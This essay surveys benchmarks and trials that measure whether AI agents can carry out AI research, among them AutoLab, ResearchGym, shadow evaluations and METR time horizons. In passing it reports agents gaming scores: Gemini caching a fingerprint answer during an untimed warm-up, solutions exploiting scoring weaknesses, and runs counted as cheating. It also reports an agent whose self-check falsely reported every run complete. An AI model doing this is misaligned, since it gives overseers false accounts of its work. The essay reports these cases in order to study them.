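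Success with short rules may not carry over to longer ones. *NewtonBench* contains 324 tasks in which an agent investigates simulated physical systems. The laws of these systems differ from the real ones, so the agent cannot rely on recall. Eleven leading models could discover some of the laws, but their performance fell steeply as the systems became more complex.

Failing a hidden-rule game does not rule out research ability either. Most of Wason's participants announced a wrong rule first, and scientists can show confirmation bias too, but their colleagues and reviewers look for the tests they missed. A company could similarly have a second agent try to refute every result, so an agent that fails such a game alone might still do useful research as part of a group.

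## Machine-learning tasks that a program can score

A hidden-rule game imitates one part of research, but a test can also use actual research work, such as training a model, speeding up a program or improving on a published method. To make this work scorable, a designer settles most of what a researcher would otherwise have to decide, including the goal, the data, the computing budget and the measure of success. The designer also writes a program that calculates the measure on data the agent has not seen.

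A researcher also needs a human result to compare with the agent's, because an error rate of 12% is hard to interpret without knowing what a good engineer would have achieved. She can pay experts to attempt the task, take the figure from a published paper, or have a specialist write a good solution.

### Paying experts

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR, 2024), the model for many later tests, compares agents with paid human experts in seven environments. In one, the agent must make a short program for a graphics processor run faster. In another, it uses small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger run. The 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, with the same starting code and scoring as the agents.

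The result depended on the time available:

| Total time per environment | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | Best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | Experts scored slightly higher |
| 32 hours | Experts scored twice as high |

The totals could cover several attempts, of which only the best counted. Agents wrote and tested solutions much faster than people, which helped most when time was short, but people made better use of additional hours. A test limited to two hours would have suggested that agents were already better at research engineering than the experts.

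METR later added these environments to the tasks it uses to measure time horizons. The best models now have horizons well above eight hours, so the experts may no longer have their narrow lead at eight hours. But a horizon summarises performance on many kinds of task, and it does not show whether experts or models would score higher on these seven environments given 32 hours.

### Taking the human result from a paper

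Designers of test tasks can take the score to beat from published papers instead of producing it themselves. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 tasks from 17 machine-learning papers. Each task consists of a problem, a dataset and a measure. In one, the agent must build a model that predicts how closely two sentences are related in meaning, and the score to beat is a correlation of 0.854, published in 2024. The agent gets 24 hours and one graphics processor, but no starting code.

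Agents beat the best published human result on four tasks and fell short on the other 16. The failures are weak evidence about current agents, because the models included GPT-4o and o3-mini, which were old when the study appeared in February 2026. The four wins also need careful interpretation, because the agents may have had better materials than the people they beat. Some of the human records date from as early as 2020, and the agents could use pretrained models from the internet.

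Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) made the comparison stricter in *ResearchGym*. They chose five papers that had won distinctions at conferences in 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code. They kept the data, the scoring program and the older methods it had improved on. An agent had to invent a method that beat the older ones and, ideally, the removed one.

An agent running GPT-5 made three attempts at each paper and beat the strongest older method in one of the 15. That attempt concerned a way to explain a model's predictions about data that change over time. The paper used two measures, both better when higher:

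| | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Best older method | 0.448 | 0.573 |
| The paper's own method | 0.463 | 0.602 |
| The agent's best attempt | 0.589 | 0.525 |

The agent won easily on the first measure but did worse than the older method on the second. Garikaparthi and colleagues count this as beating the paper because they divide each score by the paper's and average the results. The same calculation can make a failure look like a near miss. On another task, the agent's best accuracy was 80.4%, which is 91% of the paper's 88.0% but lower than the 86.8% reached by the older method, which the agent already had.

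The researchers described the missing method's main idea to the agent and let it try again, to test whether it lacked ideas or the ability to carry them out. It usually understood the idea but still did not beat the older methods. In one attempt, it planned a program to generate extra training data, but the program never produced any. Giving the best attempts another 12 hours and $10 of model use did not help either.

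There were only a few of these trials, but they suggest that poor execution limited GPT-5 more than a lack of ideas did. The agents also had too few ideas. In more than 20 attempts at one task, all the methods followed the same basic recipe under different names. Some agents also watched a program for long periods without noticing that it had stalled.

Newer models may have overcome much of this, but repeating the test with them would be difficult. The researchers chose five papers that were unlikely to be in GPT-5's training data and blocked 160 related web pages. A model trained a year later could have all five in its training data and would only need to recall the methods.

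### AutoLab

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLab*, used solutions written by specialists. Each of their 36 tasks begins with a program that works but is slow or inaccurate, and the agent has between two and 12 hours to improve it. The tasks fall into four families:

- **Model development** (7 tasks) includes training a language model from scratch and choosing data to make an existing model follow instructions better.
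- **System optimisation** (15) means speeding up ordinary software, such as sorting or search.
- **Puzzles and challenges** (10) are algorithm problems that depend on one main insight.
- **CUDA** (4) means writing fast code for Nvidia's graphics processors.

When the aim is speed, the score uses logarithms, so that doubling the speed always earns the same number of points:

score = ½ × log(starting time ÷ agent's time) ÷ log(starting time ÷ specialist's time)

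Scores range from 0 to 1. In one task, the starting program took 750 milliseconds and the specialist's took 100. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 18 milliseconds after 44 rounds of changes and measurements, which gives a score of about 0.93. Matching the specialist would score 0.5 on this task, but it scores 1 on tasks with a measure that has a natural limit, such as accuracy. An average across all 36 tasks is useful for comparing models, but because of this difference it is not a percentage of expert performance.

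In the first trials, Opus 4.6 averaged 0.68 and the next-best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 0.50. Xu and colleagues found that continuing to measure and revise mattered more than the quality of the first attempt. About a quarter of the runs by the 11 main models scored zero. Some agents ran out of time before submitting anything, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often stopped after very little exploration.

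Whether an agent stops early depends partly on how it is prompted and run. On 25 of the tasks, Kimi K2.6 scored an average of 0.21 in one harness and 0.64 in another that included an instruction to keep improving its solution.

### What the agents did with their time

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, repeated the 36 tasks with seven models, most of them newer. Each model attempted every task three times, for a total of 756 runs and about $100,000 in model costs. All the agents ran in Claude Code, and the task instructions that Li and colleagues published told them not to stop at the first improvement.

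Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average, 0.739, and DeepSeek V4 Pro the lowest, 0.502. Counting only each model's best attempt at each task cut the gap by about half. The weaker models could often find a good solution, but less reliably. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored at least 0.12 higher than they had in the first trials. The new harness and instructions probably account for much of the gain, although differences in hardware can also affect the scores.

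To find where agents lost points, Li and colleagues calculated three measures from the record of each run. *Solution framing* is higher when an agent finds a strong solution early. *Execution* is the share of its changes that ran correctly, with deductions for failed builds. *Feedback control* measures whether the agent kept its best result and recovered after a change made the result worse.

Execution was high for every model, between 0.88 and 0.97. On model development, agents could nearly always produce a training program that ran (execution averaged 0.985), but they had more trouble keeping a good result once they had one (feedback control was 0.743, the lowest of any family). On CUDA tasks, they struggled to find a good approach in the first place.

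The feedback control score is hard to interpret for agents that submitted few rounds of changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.920 but submitted only about 2.5 rounds per run, so it had few chances to make its results worse.

The researchers also tested whether agents learned from their own work. Halfway through a run, they restarted the agent with its current program but without its notes or memory, and compared the next version of the program with the one from the original run. On average, memory helped six of the seven models. LongCat-2.0 gained the most, 0.145 points, and Opus 4.7 gained 0.036. Memory could also mislead an agent, as when DeepSeek tried a strong algorithm, found it slow and gave it up. The restarted copy tried the algorithm again, implemented it correctly and overtook the original.

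In another experiment, each model wrote down lessons from one task and used them on others. DeepSeek's lessons stressed checking constraints and undoing bad changes. Thirteen of its 57 runs scored zero without the lessons, and none did with them. Gemini's lessons led it to cheat. One task was to speed up a program that calculates a digital fingerprint of a large file. Gemini stored the answer during an untimed warm-up and returned it during the timed run, which raised its score by 0.62 without making the calculation faster.

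To assess originality, Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 classify each model's best solution to each task, 252 in all, and then checked by hand the ones it had labelled new. Only three used a new approach. Another 111 combined several established techniques, and 16 exploited a weakness in the scoring. The researchers conclude that current agents are more like engineering optimisers than autonomous researchers.

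That description fits the runs, but the tasks encourage combining known methods. Xu and colleagues classify many of them as textbook problems with well-known techniques, so a human expert would probably combine known methods too. Nobody counted how many of the specialists' solutions were new. The manual check could remove false claims of novelty, but it could not find new ideas that Opus 4.8 had missed.

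### Do puzzle scores predict research scores?

Because AutoLab includes both puzzles and model development, its results offer a direct test of whether one can stand in for the other. These are the scores from the seven-model study:

| Model | Puzzles, average | Model development, average | Puzzles, best of three | Model development, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.923 | 0.833 |
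| GLM-5.2 | 0.881 | 0.641 | 0.927 | 0.749 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.879 | 0.623 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.816 | 0.645 | 0.908 | 0.819 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.793 | 0.567 | 0.894 | 0.806 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.785 | 0.614 | 0.853 | 0.736 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.731 | 0.529 | 0.881 | 0.750 |

A *rank correlation* measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With *n* models and no ties, the formula is

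rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n*³ − *n*)

When the seven models are ranked by average score, the ranks of Opus, GLM, GPT and Gemini each differ by two places between puzzles and model development, those of Kimi and LongCat differ by one, and DeepSeek's is the same. The squared differences add up to 18, so the rank correlation is 1 − 108/336, or 0.68. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would agree at least this well about one time in twenty.

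The other families provide a useful comparison. This table shows how well each family's ranking agrees with the ranking on model development, including the 11 main models in the first trials:

| Family | Seven models, average | Seven models, best of three | Eleven earlier models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| System optimisation | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| CUDA | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

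Puzzles look like the worst substitute for model development in the first column, but in the other two they do about as well as system optimisation, which seems much closer to an engineer's job. The low figures in the middle column are partly noise, because four of the seven models have best scores on model development between 0.736 and 0.750, and a tiny change in one task could reorder them.

For some of the earlier models, the puzzle score would have been a poor guide for someone choosing a model for research. Grok 4.20 came fourth of 11 on puzzles, with 0.53, but last on model development, with 0.13. MiniMax-M2.7 scored 0.26 on puzzles but tied for fourth on model development.

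These results weakly support using puzzles as stand-ins, but only puzzles like AutoLab's. In one, the agent designs a circuit that sorts 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. In another, it trains the smallest model it can that plays a simple board game well, which is close to model development. All of the puzzles allow code and hours of trial and error, so the results are not evidence about sliding-tile puzzles solved without code.

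Comparing models at one date also doesn't show whether success on puzzles comes before success in research, or by how long, which is what a forecaster most wants to know. Someone would have to run both kinds of task on successive generations of models to see which scores rise first.

### METR's time horizon

Tests like these use different units, so a score of 0.68 on AutoLab can't be compared directly with four wins out of 20 on AIRS-Bench. METR's time horizon offers a common scale by measuring a task's difficulty as the time it takes a skilled person.

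METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records which ones an agent completes. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent has a 50% chance of success. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the agent completes 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The agent may finish such tasks much faster than a person.

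Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026. The forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* says its author had recently predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, based partly on a long-run trend in which horizons doubled a little less than twice a year. But the post warns against taking the 12 hours literally, because the set has few very long tasks and METR more often has to estimate how long those would take a person.

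A common scale lets forecasters extend the trend, and AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* uses this as one of its methods for predicting when AI will match the best human coders. The predicted date depends heavily on the doubling time. The horizon must double about 3.7 times to go from 12 hours to a working month of 160 hours. That takes 26 months if it doubles every seven months, but 13 months at the 3.5-month doubling time Greenblatt gives for 2025. The forecaster must also decide how long a task has to be before it counts as research, because the trend doesn't determine that.

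Cheating also makes scores uncertain, because an agent may read the stored answers or change the program that grades it, as Gemini in effect did with its fingerprint. METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol three time horizons, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks that each take a person ten hours. It completes 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40. If *b* is 1 and we use only these tasks, the horizon is as follows:

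| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 40 of 100 | 6.7 hours |
| Leave out | 40 of 80 | 10 hours |
| Count as success | 60 of 100 | 15 hours |

Counting cheating as failure can understate the agent's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for work the agent did not do. Leaving the runs out is misleading if agents cheat mostly on tasks they could not otherwise solve. For forecasting research automation, the first figure is the safest measure of useful work, since a company can't build on a faked result. The difference between the first and last figures shows how far the agent's results depend on someone checking them.

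### Very large tasks that are cheap to check

The horizon also differs greatly between kinds of task. Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's report on large software projects, thinks it is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks for software that is easy and cheap to check and needs few new ideas. He had expected it to be about four times as long. For work picked at random inside AI companies, he thinks it is a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. If METR's figure is 12 hours, the horizon would be about six working weeks for easily checked software and four to six hours for ordinary company work.

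His explanation is that the agent can write a set of tests and then keep changing its program until it passes them. Suppose a project has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. Without checks, it almost never gets all 100 right. If a test catches every mistake and the agent can try each step up to three times, each step fails only once in a thousand projects, and the whole project succeeds about 90% of the time. Companies can also use checks that are easy to run to train models on such tasks.

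Greenblatt tried this with a harness that divided the work among many copies of a model. He gave it two software projects that would take people between three and 30 years of labour, and judged that each run produced three to 12 months' worth of useful work, though the code was poor. The agents did less well on an AI research task, where the aim was to improve something that experts had already optimised. They made between a few days' and just over a week's progress, spent most of their time on small adjustments, and were bad at choosing which ideas to pursue.

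In the discussion of the Redwood Research report, one commenter questioned whether the horizon on these software projects was so long. The commenter argued that a large team could complete many of them even if each person worked for only a few days, fixed one failing test and left, so the horizon might be a few days or a week. Greenblatt agreed that this was reasonably likely, but replied that agents could then have large effects despite a short horizon, because companies can divide the work in the same way. How much this helps with AI research depends on how much of the research companies can divide.

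Another commenter criticized one of the examples, the compiler that Claude wrote almost unaided. He said its hard parts were copied or missing and that it was more than 100,000 times slower than an ordinary compiler. If he is right, the project shows that agents can satisfy a large set of tests, but it is much weaker evidence that they can write software people would want to use.

Greenblatt still raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to about 26%. By "full" he means that a company could dismiss all its human researchers and slow down by only about 5%. Agents had advanced faster than he expected, and he thinks their horizon on easily checked tasks has begun to grow faster than exponentially. An agent that can notice and fix nearly all its mistakes can keep working almost indefinitely, so each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

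Greenblatt does not think most AI research is like these software projects. Agents can already help by writing fast code for an experiment that someone has specified, building internal tools or testing prompts against a cheap benchmark. But many experiments need costly training runs, so an agent can't keep trying until something works and has to choose a few promising experiments. Greenblatt thinks agents' judgement about such choices is poor and improving much more slowly than their general ability to act. At the rate of improvement he saw in early 2026, agents still seemed at least several years from matching the research taste of the best human experts.

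## Open-ended research questions

An open-ended research question, unlike a scored task, leaves the agent to decide what evidence would answer it. Someone must then judge the result, and a paper may look competent without answering the question.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left that judgement to people who had spent months on the same question. They chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. For each one, an agent received the central question and wrote its own paper to answer it. One of the original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*.

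Some developers have instead sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. But reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

### Two questions, two rejections

The first question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality by adjusting its weights, the numbers it learns in training. They might, for example, make it more cautious without making it more formal. The second question was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as medical records. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from its examples. The agent had to design an alarm that would detect such a fall but ignore harmless changes, without seeing the correct answers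 for the new data.

Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, rented graphics processors and full internet access. It ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, and could get reviews of its drafts from a copy of itself and from other AI tools. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the finished paper on personality, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the one on TabPFN:

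| | Personality | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

Africa objected that the agent seemed to have picked the personality traits by hand and that its main measure was close to circular. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then counted how many typical words the model used. A model could score well by picking up the vocabulary alone. Africa also saw no use for the method, since the agent's own results showed it was no better than an existing one.

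Nguyen's main complaint was that the agent tried a few signals from inside TabPFN, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could, a logical error he called "proof by example". The alarm the agent proposed instead was very close to published methods. It did fairly well on artificial changes to the data, scoring 0.76 where guessing scores 0.5, but scored only 0.60 on real changes.

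The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The team stepped in to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Before the trials, 9 of 11 collaborators expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. In tests by Garikaparthi and colleagues, GPT-5 often understood a method but could not make it work. Opus 4.8 could carry out its plans, so its choice of plans mattered more.

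The agents' first ideas were good, and both reviewers recognised approaches they had considered early in their own work. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were disappointing. In the personality project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had more than 100 hours left.

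Across 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. A reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about these two papers, so its verdicts don't show that models can already judge research and only need to act on their judgements.

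### How much two cases can show

Two rejections are weak evidence about how often agents would fail. Twelve collaborators had predicted a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that figure were right and the two outcomes were independent, both papers would fail about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The logs are more informative than the scores because the same mistakes appear in both projects.

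Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. They again found that the experiments were too small to settle the question and contributed nothing new. This time the agent found and used a real dataset in which the new data differed from the examples, but it used up its whole model budget in just over two days. This is the team's own judgment of the run, and they report no scores for it from the paper's authors.

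The rerun makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures, but it doesn't rule out the harness. A commenter on the team's essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argued that keeping track of time and deciding when to stop exploring depend on the whole system, not just the model. In ARC-AGI-3, a better record of earlier moves greatly changed the same model's scores. The bug also crashed OpenClaw 14 times in the TabPFN project and five times in the other, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time.

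The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they acknowledge that this could have affected their choices. They published the reviews so that others could check them. A more serious gap is that nobody asked a good researcher to answer either question in six days for comparison. The original authors took months. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they could not just report that they had failed.

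### Turning a scientist's standards into a checklist

A larger trial is possible if the experts set their standards in advance. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and state what a successful one would have to achieve. Lee and Kim's team turned these standards into detailed checklists. The 15 problems are mostly in natural science and scientific computing. In about half of them, the agent is given a question, such as how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate, and must work out which experiment would answer it.

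Nine agents attempted every problem, and none of their 135 papers met all the conditions for honesty, completeness and scientific success. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing every honesty check, but only one of those 11 was also complete. Opus 4.8, the model in the shadow evaluations, had no paper that passed every honesty check.

This standard is strict because a paper fails if it misses one item. The most common fault, found in 128 papers, was inadequate files or records. A scientist might forgive that if the finding were sound, but 83 papers also missed scientific targets. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the items for scientific success, Astra passed on four problems. Astra was also the judge, so a different judge needs to confirm its lead over the other models.

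The agents knew the conditions beforehand, and many failed because they checked their work too leniently. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but omitted four from the program that launched them. It then wrote a second program to check for missing results and gave it the same incomplete list, so the check reported that all 41 runs were complete.

In these trials, a scientist still chose the direction. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a trial in which agents chose their own questions. Two AI models each reviewed five of the resulting papers twice. Both gave high marks for correctness and lower marks for novelty. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they thought a reader could partly have guessed the main result from how the agent set up the study. Neither model clearly recommended any of the papers for a main conference. Without human reviews, it is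 hard to know how far to trust these verdicts, but they fit the pattern of sound work on unambitious questions.

### Requests from real projects

Researchers more often ask an agent for one step than for a whole paper. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) collected records of researchers working with agents on their own projects and stopped each record at a real request, such as repairing a training program. The agent being tested receives the request, a summary of earlier decisions that still apply, and the project's files as they were at that point, including outdated versions and failed attempts.

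To score the work, Lin and colleagues wrote a checklist of about 16 yes-or-no requirements for each of 75 tasks. Some come directly from the request. Others come from the researcher's later complaints, but only those a competent colleague could have foreseen. An agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement.

GPT-6.1 Sol passed 66% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 57%, and the other five models passed fewer than 40%. Sol met an average of 93% of the requirements on each task, and most of its failed attempts missed only one or two. Many failures involved requirements that the latest request did not repeat. When Lin and colleagues counted only the explicit instructions and general professional standards, three of the weaker models passed about 69% of tasks. The same work passed only 28% to 40% of the time when the researchers also counted requirements from earlier decisions and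 the project's files.

One task was to repair a program that matched photographs to three-dimensional scans. In two attempts, the agent got training running again. One attempt met all 20 requirements, but the other met only 16 because the agent changed how the method measured errors and labelled overlapping regions. A researcher who checked only that training had resumed would have accepted both attempts and might have published results for the wrong method.

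Agents had more trouble designing and running experiments than writing code. Averaged over the seven models, they met all the coding requirements on 71% of the tasks that had any, compared with 59% for design and 57% for running experiments. The number of requirements does not explain this gap, since coding had slightly more per task than either of the others. The rate for preparing data and software, 86%, may be high largely because there were only about two requirements per task, and shorter checklists are easier to complete.

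A language model marked the answers. When two other models re-marked part of the work, they agreed with each other on 93% of the requirements, but they could be making the same mistakes. Lin and colleagues have not yet compared the marks with those of independent human judges. The tasks also leave the overall direction to the researcher, so they test how well an agent follows the researcher's judgement more than whether it can exercise its own.

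### Can citations measure taste?

TastyBench, a small early-stage benchmark, tries to isolate research taste by removing all engineering. A model reads descriptions of two research ideas, without their results, and predicts which will matter more. TastyBench measures importance by *citation velocity*, the rate at which a published paper gains citations. A paper that steadily gains 60 citations over 15 months has a velocity of four a month.

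The test used 38 papers that proposed new algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. They were selected from 200 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The model being tested chose between pairs of papers, and its choices were combined into a ranking, much as chess players are ranked from the results of individual games. The score was the correlation between this ranking and the papers' ranking by citation velocity.

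Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, no better than some weaker models. Longer descriptions of the methods did not help much. Gemini reached a correlation of 0.525 when it could read the full introductions and methods sections, but those sections often discuss the results.

Low scores here are only weak evidence of poor taste. Citations also depend on fame, timing and fashion, and TastyBench concedes that the measure is flawed. It did not test human researchers, who might also do badly, and it claims only that the models lacked superhuman taste. With only 38 papers, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation above 0.16 or below -0.16 about a third of the time. The sample also leaves out papers with fewer than 20 citations, so the models never had to distinguish a promising idea from one that the field ignored.

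### What the laboratories report

AI companies can measure research automation directly by looking at how much of their own research AI does. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. People still set the priorities, so the claim is more about carrying out research than choosing it. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

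The same month, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported a new index from Anthropic. The share of work that Claude "leads" had been under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, so "leads" is weaker than it sounds, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic also said it had found no sustained doubling of its research speed.

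Outsiders can't easily check these figures, which come from the laboratories themselves. METR has since made a partial check at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives an estimate of 1.9 times, based on Anthropic's benchmark index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the improvement to using AI in research, but considered that share very uncertain.

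METR's estimate makes a large speed-up more plausible than Anthropic's September statement alone suggested. It does not flatly contradict that statement, because the interval includes values below two and the review continued until late October. In informal polls, some employees thought the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. Even if they were right about their own tasks, the company's progress also depended on computing power and on work that AI could not speed up.

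METR's evidence still came from Anthropic, which removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The index favours easily checked tasks, so it may exaggerate the improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

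### Paleka's objection

Daniel Paleka argues in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* that tests of autonomous research are a poor guide to how fast a lab is speeding up. A company can gain a great deal by shortening the time between a researcher's idea and its result. AI can help with this without having to choose good research questions, by turning instructions into code, running experiments, looking for bugs and alerting researchers when something goes wrong.

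Paleka also thinks these skills are easier to train. A developer can generate many examples of a bug and reward a model for finding it, or train a model to imitate what the company's researchers type. Finding out whether an idea was good takes much longer and yields far fewer examples. Models could therefore quickly get better at assisting researchers while remaining poor at doing research on their own.

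The METR review supports him. It found that Anthropic's researchers used models mainly as assistants and that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that development had still sped up considerably. Scientists elsewhere also seem to delegate analysis more readily than ideas. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* reports an Anthropic study of 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions in Claude's chat and Cowork apps and 48.1% in Claude Code, compared with 27.6% of researchers' working time. Forming ideas and hypotheses made up 4.2% and 2.1% of those sessions respectively, compared with 7.1% of working time.

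Kirgis and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the skills they tested may not be essential to faster AI development. They expect rapid progress on problems with a clear measure of success, such as making existing systems more efficient, but they doubt this progress would spread to AI research as a whole.

An agent's failure to complete a research project alone is some evidence of how much it can speed up research. People have to do the part it can't, and that part limits the overall speed-up. Some weaknesses also make an agent worse both as an assistant and as an independent researcher. If it wrongly reports that every experiment is complete, for example, someone has to check everything it does.

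Paleka's objection applies most strongly to treating the two rejected papers as evidence that AI progress is slow. The rejections are still relevant to forecasts of full automation, because the agents failed at something they would eventually have to do without help. But assistants that speed up AI research could shorten the time until agents overcome those failures.

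## What a failure shows

The agents whose papers Africa and Nguyen rejected may have lacked research judgement. Or they may have had too little time, or a harness that crashed too often for them to use the judgement they had. Most failures have several possible explanations like these, and each predicts what will happen if the tester changes one thing and tries again:

| Explanation | Follow-up test | What it means for research automation |
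|---|---|---|
| The task is broken | Have a program or a careful person solve it | Nothing |
| The format gets in the way | Present the same problem differently, or allow longer answers or a better memory | Little, unless research work has the same format |
| Elicitation was weak | Keep the task, but improve the prompt and tools and raise the budget | Agents are closer than the score suggests |
| The ability is there but unreliable | Repeat the task, and try shorter and longer versions | Gradual improvement or better checking may be enough |
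| The ability is missing | Rule out the other four, then use many short held-out tasks | Automation has to wait, if research needs the ability |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. It makes sense to check the task itself first, since that takes little effort, and to consider last whether the agent lacks the ability.

### Broken tasks

In mid-2024 the forum post *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* suggested that language models might never reason generally, citing their poor performance at rearranging coloured blocks, planning trips and meetings, and solving ARC puzzles. It argued that if this weakness was fundamental, dangerous AGI was at least one breakthrough away.

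A reader then looked at the planning tasks. One was to schedule meetings in San Francisco. Its official solution relied on a ten-minute journey missing from the task description, and left out one of the people the traveller had to meet. Another was to plan a 14-day trip with five days in Bucharest, four in London and seven in Reykjavik, a total of 16. The trip fits into 14 days only if each of the two travel days counts towards both cities. The post's author, who had assumed that the tasks were sound, then added a warning.

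Broken tasks also lower the highest score an agent can get. If the answer key is wrong for 20 of 100 tasks, an agent that solves every task correctly scores 80%, and a forecaster may mistake the missing 20 points for a limit of the technology. A tester can find many of these faults by reading the tasks that every model fails.

### The wrong format

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, used puzzles like those in ARC to separate seeing from reasoning. Normally a model sees all of a puzzle's pictures at once and answers. They added a step in which the model first described each picture in words without seeing the others, so the descriptions could not reveal the rule. GPT-4o's success rate on Mini-ARC, which has smaller grids, rose from 8% to 20%.

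Another experiment gave a weak model, LLaVA-1.5, GPT-4o's descriptions of the images in puzzles about which objects make a board light up. LLaVA-1.5 scored 22% alone and 82.5% when working from the descriptions. GPT-4o scored 93% alone, so better descriptions closed about 85% of the gap between the two models.

Wang and colleagues traced about 80% of the failures they sampled to misread pictures. Better vision would not have fixed that many, because the researchers attributed each failure to its earliest mistake, and there may have been later ones. In a sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, the descriptions cut GPT-4o's perception errors from 39 to 24, but its reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, so it solved only seven more puzzles.

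Poor vision probably matters less in research than in grid puzzles, because a research agent works mostly with text, code and tables. Limits on time and memory matter more. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that the 3% came from o3's medium reasoning setting. At the high setting, o3 gave no answer or ran out of time on most of the puzzles, so the test could not show how much the extra reasoning helped.

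A precaution against contamination can create a format problem. To stop models from recalling solutions to the block puzzles, researchers changed the words, so that one object might "feast" another. Even the largest models then scored almost nothing. But the new wording also conflicted with the English usage that models had learned, and another version used random strings of letters that people would struggle to follow too. A fairer disguise would use unfamiliar names in ordinary sentences.

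### Weak elicitation

In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a 2026 test that resembles real laboratory work. The agent gets a sample of an unknown material, a program that simulates how heat moves through it, and the result of one heating experiment. It can design four more experiments, and then it must report properties such as the material's conductivity and predict a measurement it isn't allowed to make. Nobody tells the agent that the simulator may be wrong, for example because the real sample contains a glued joint.

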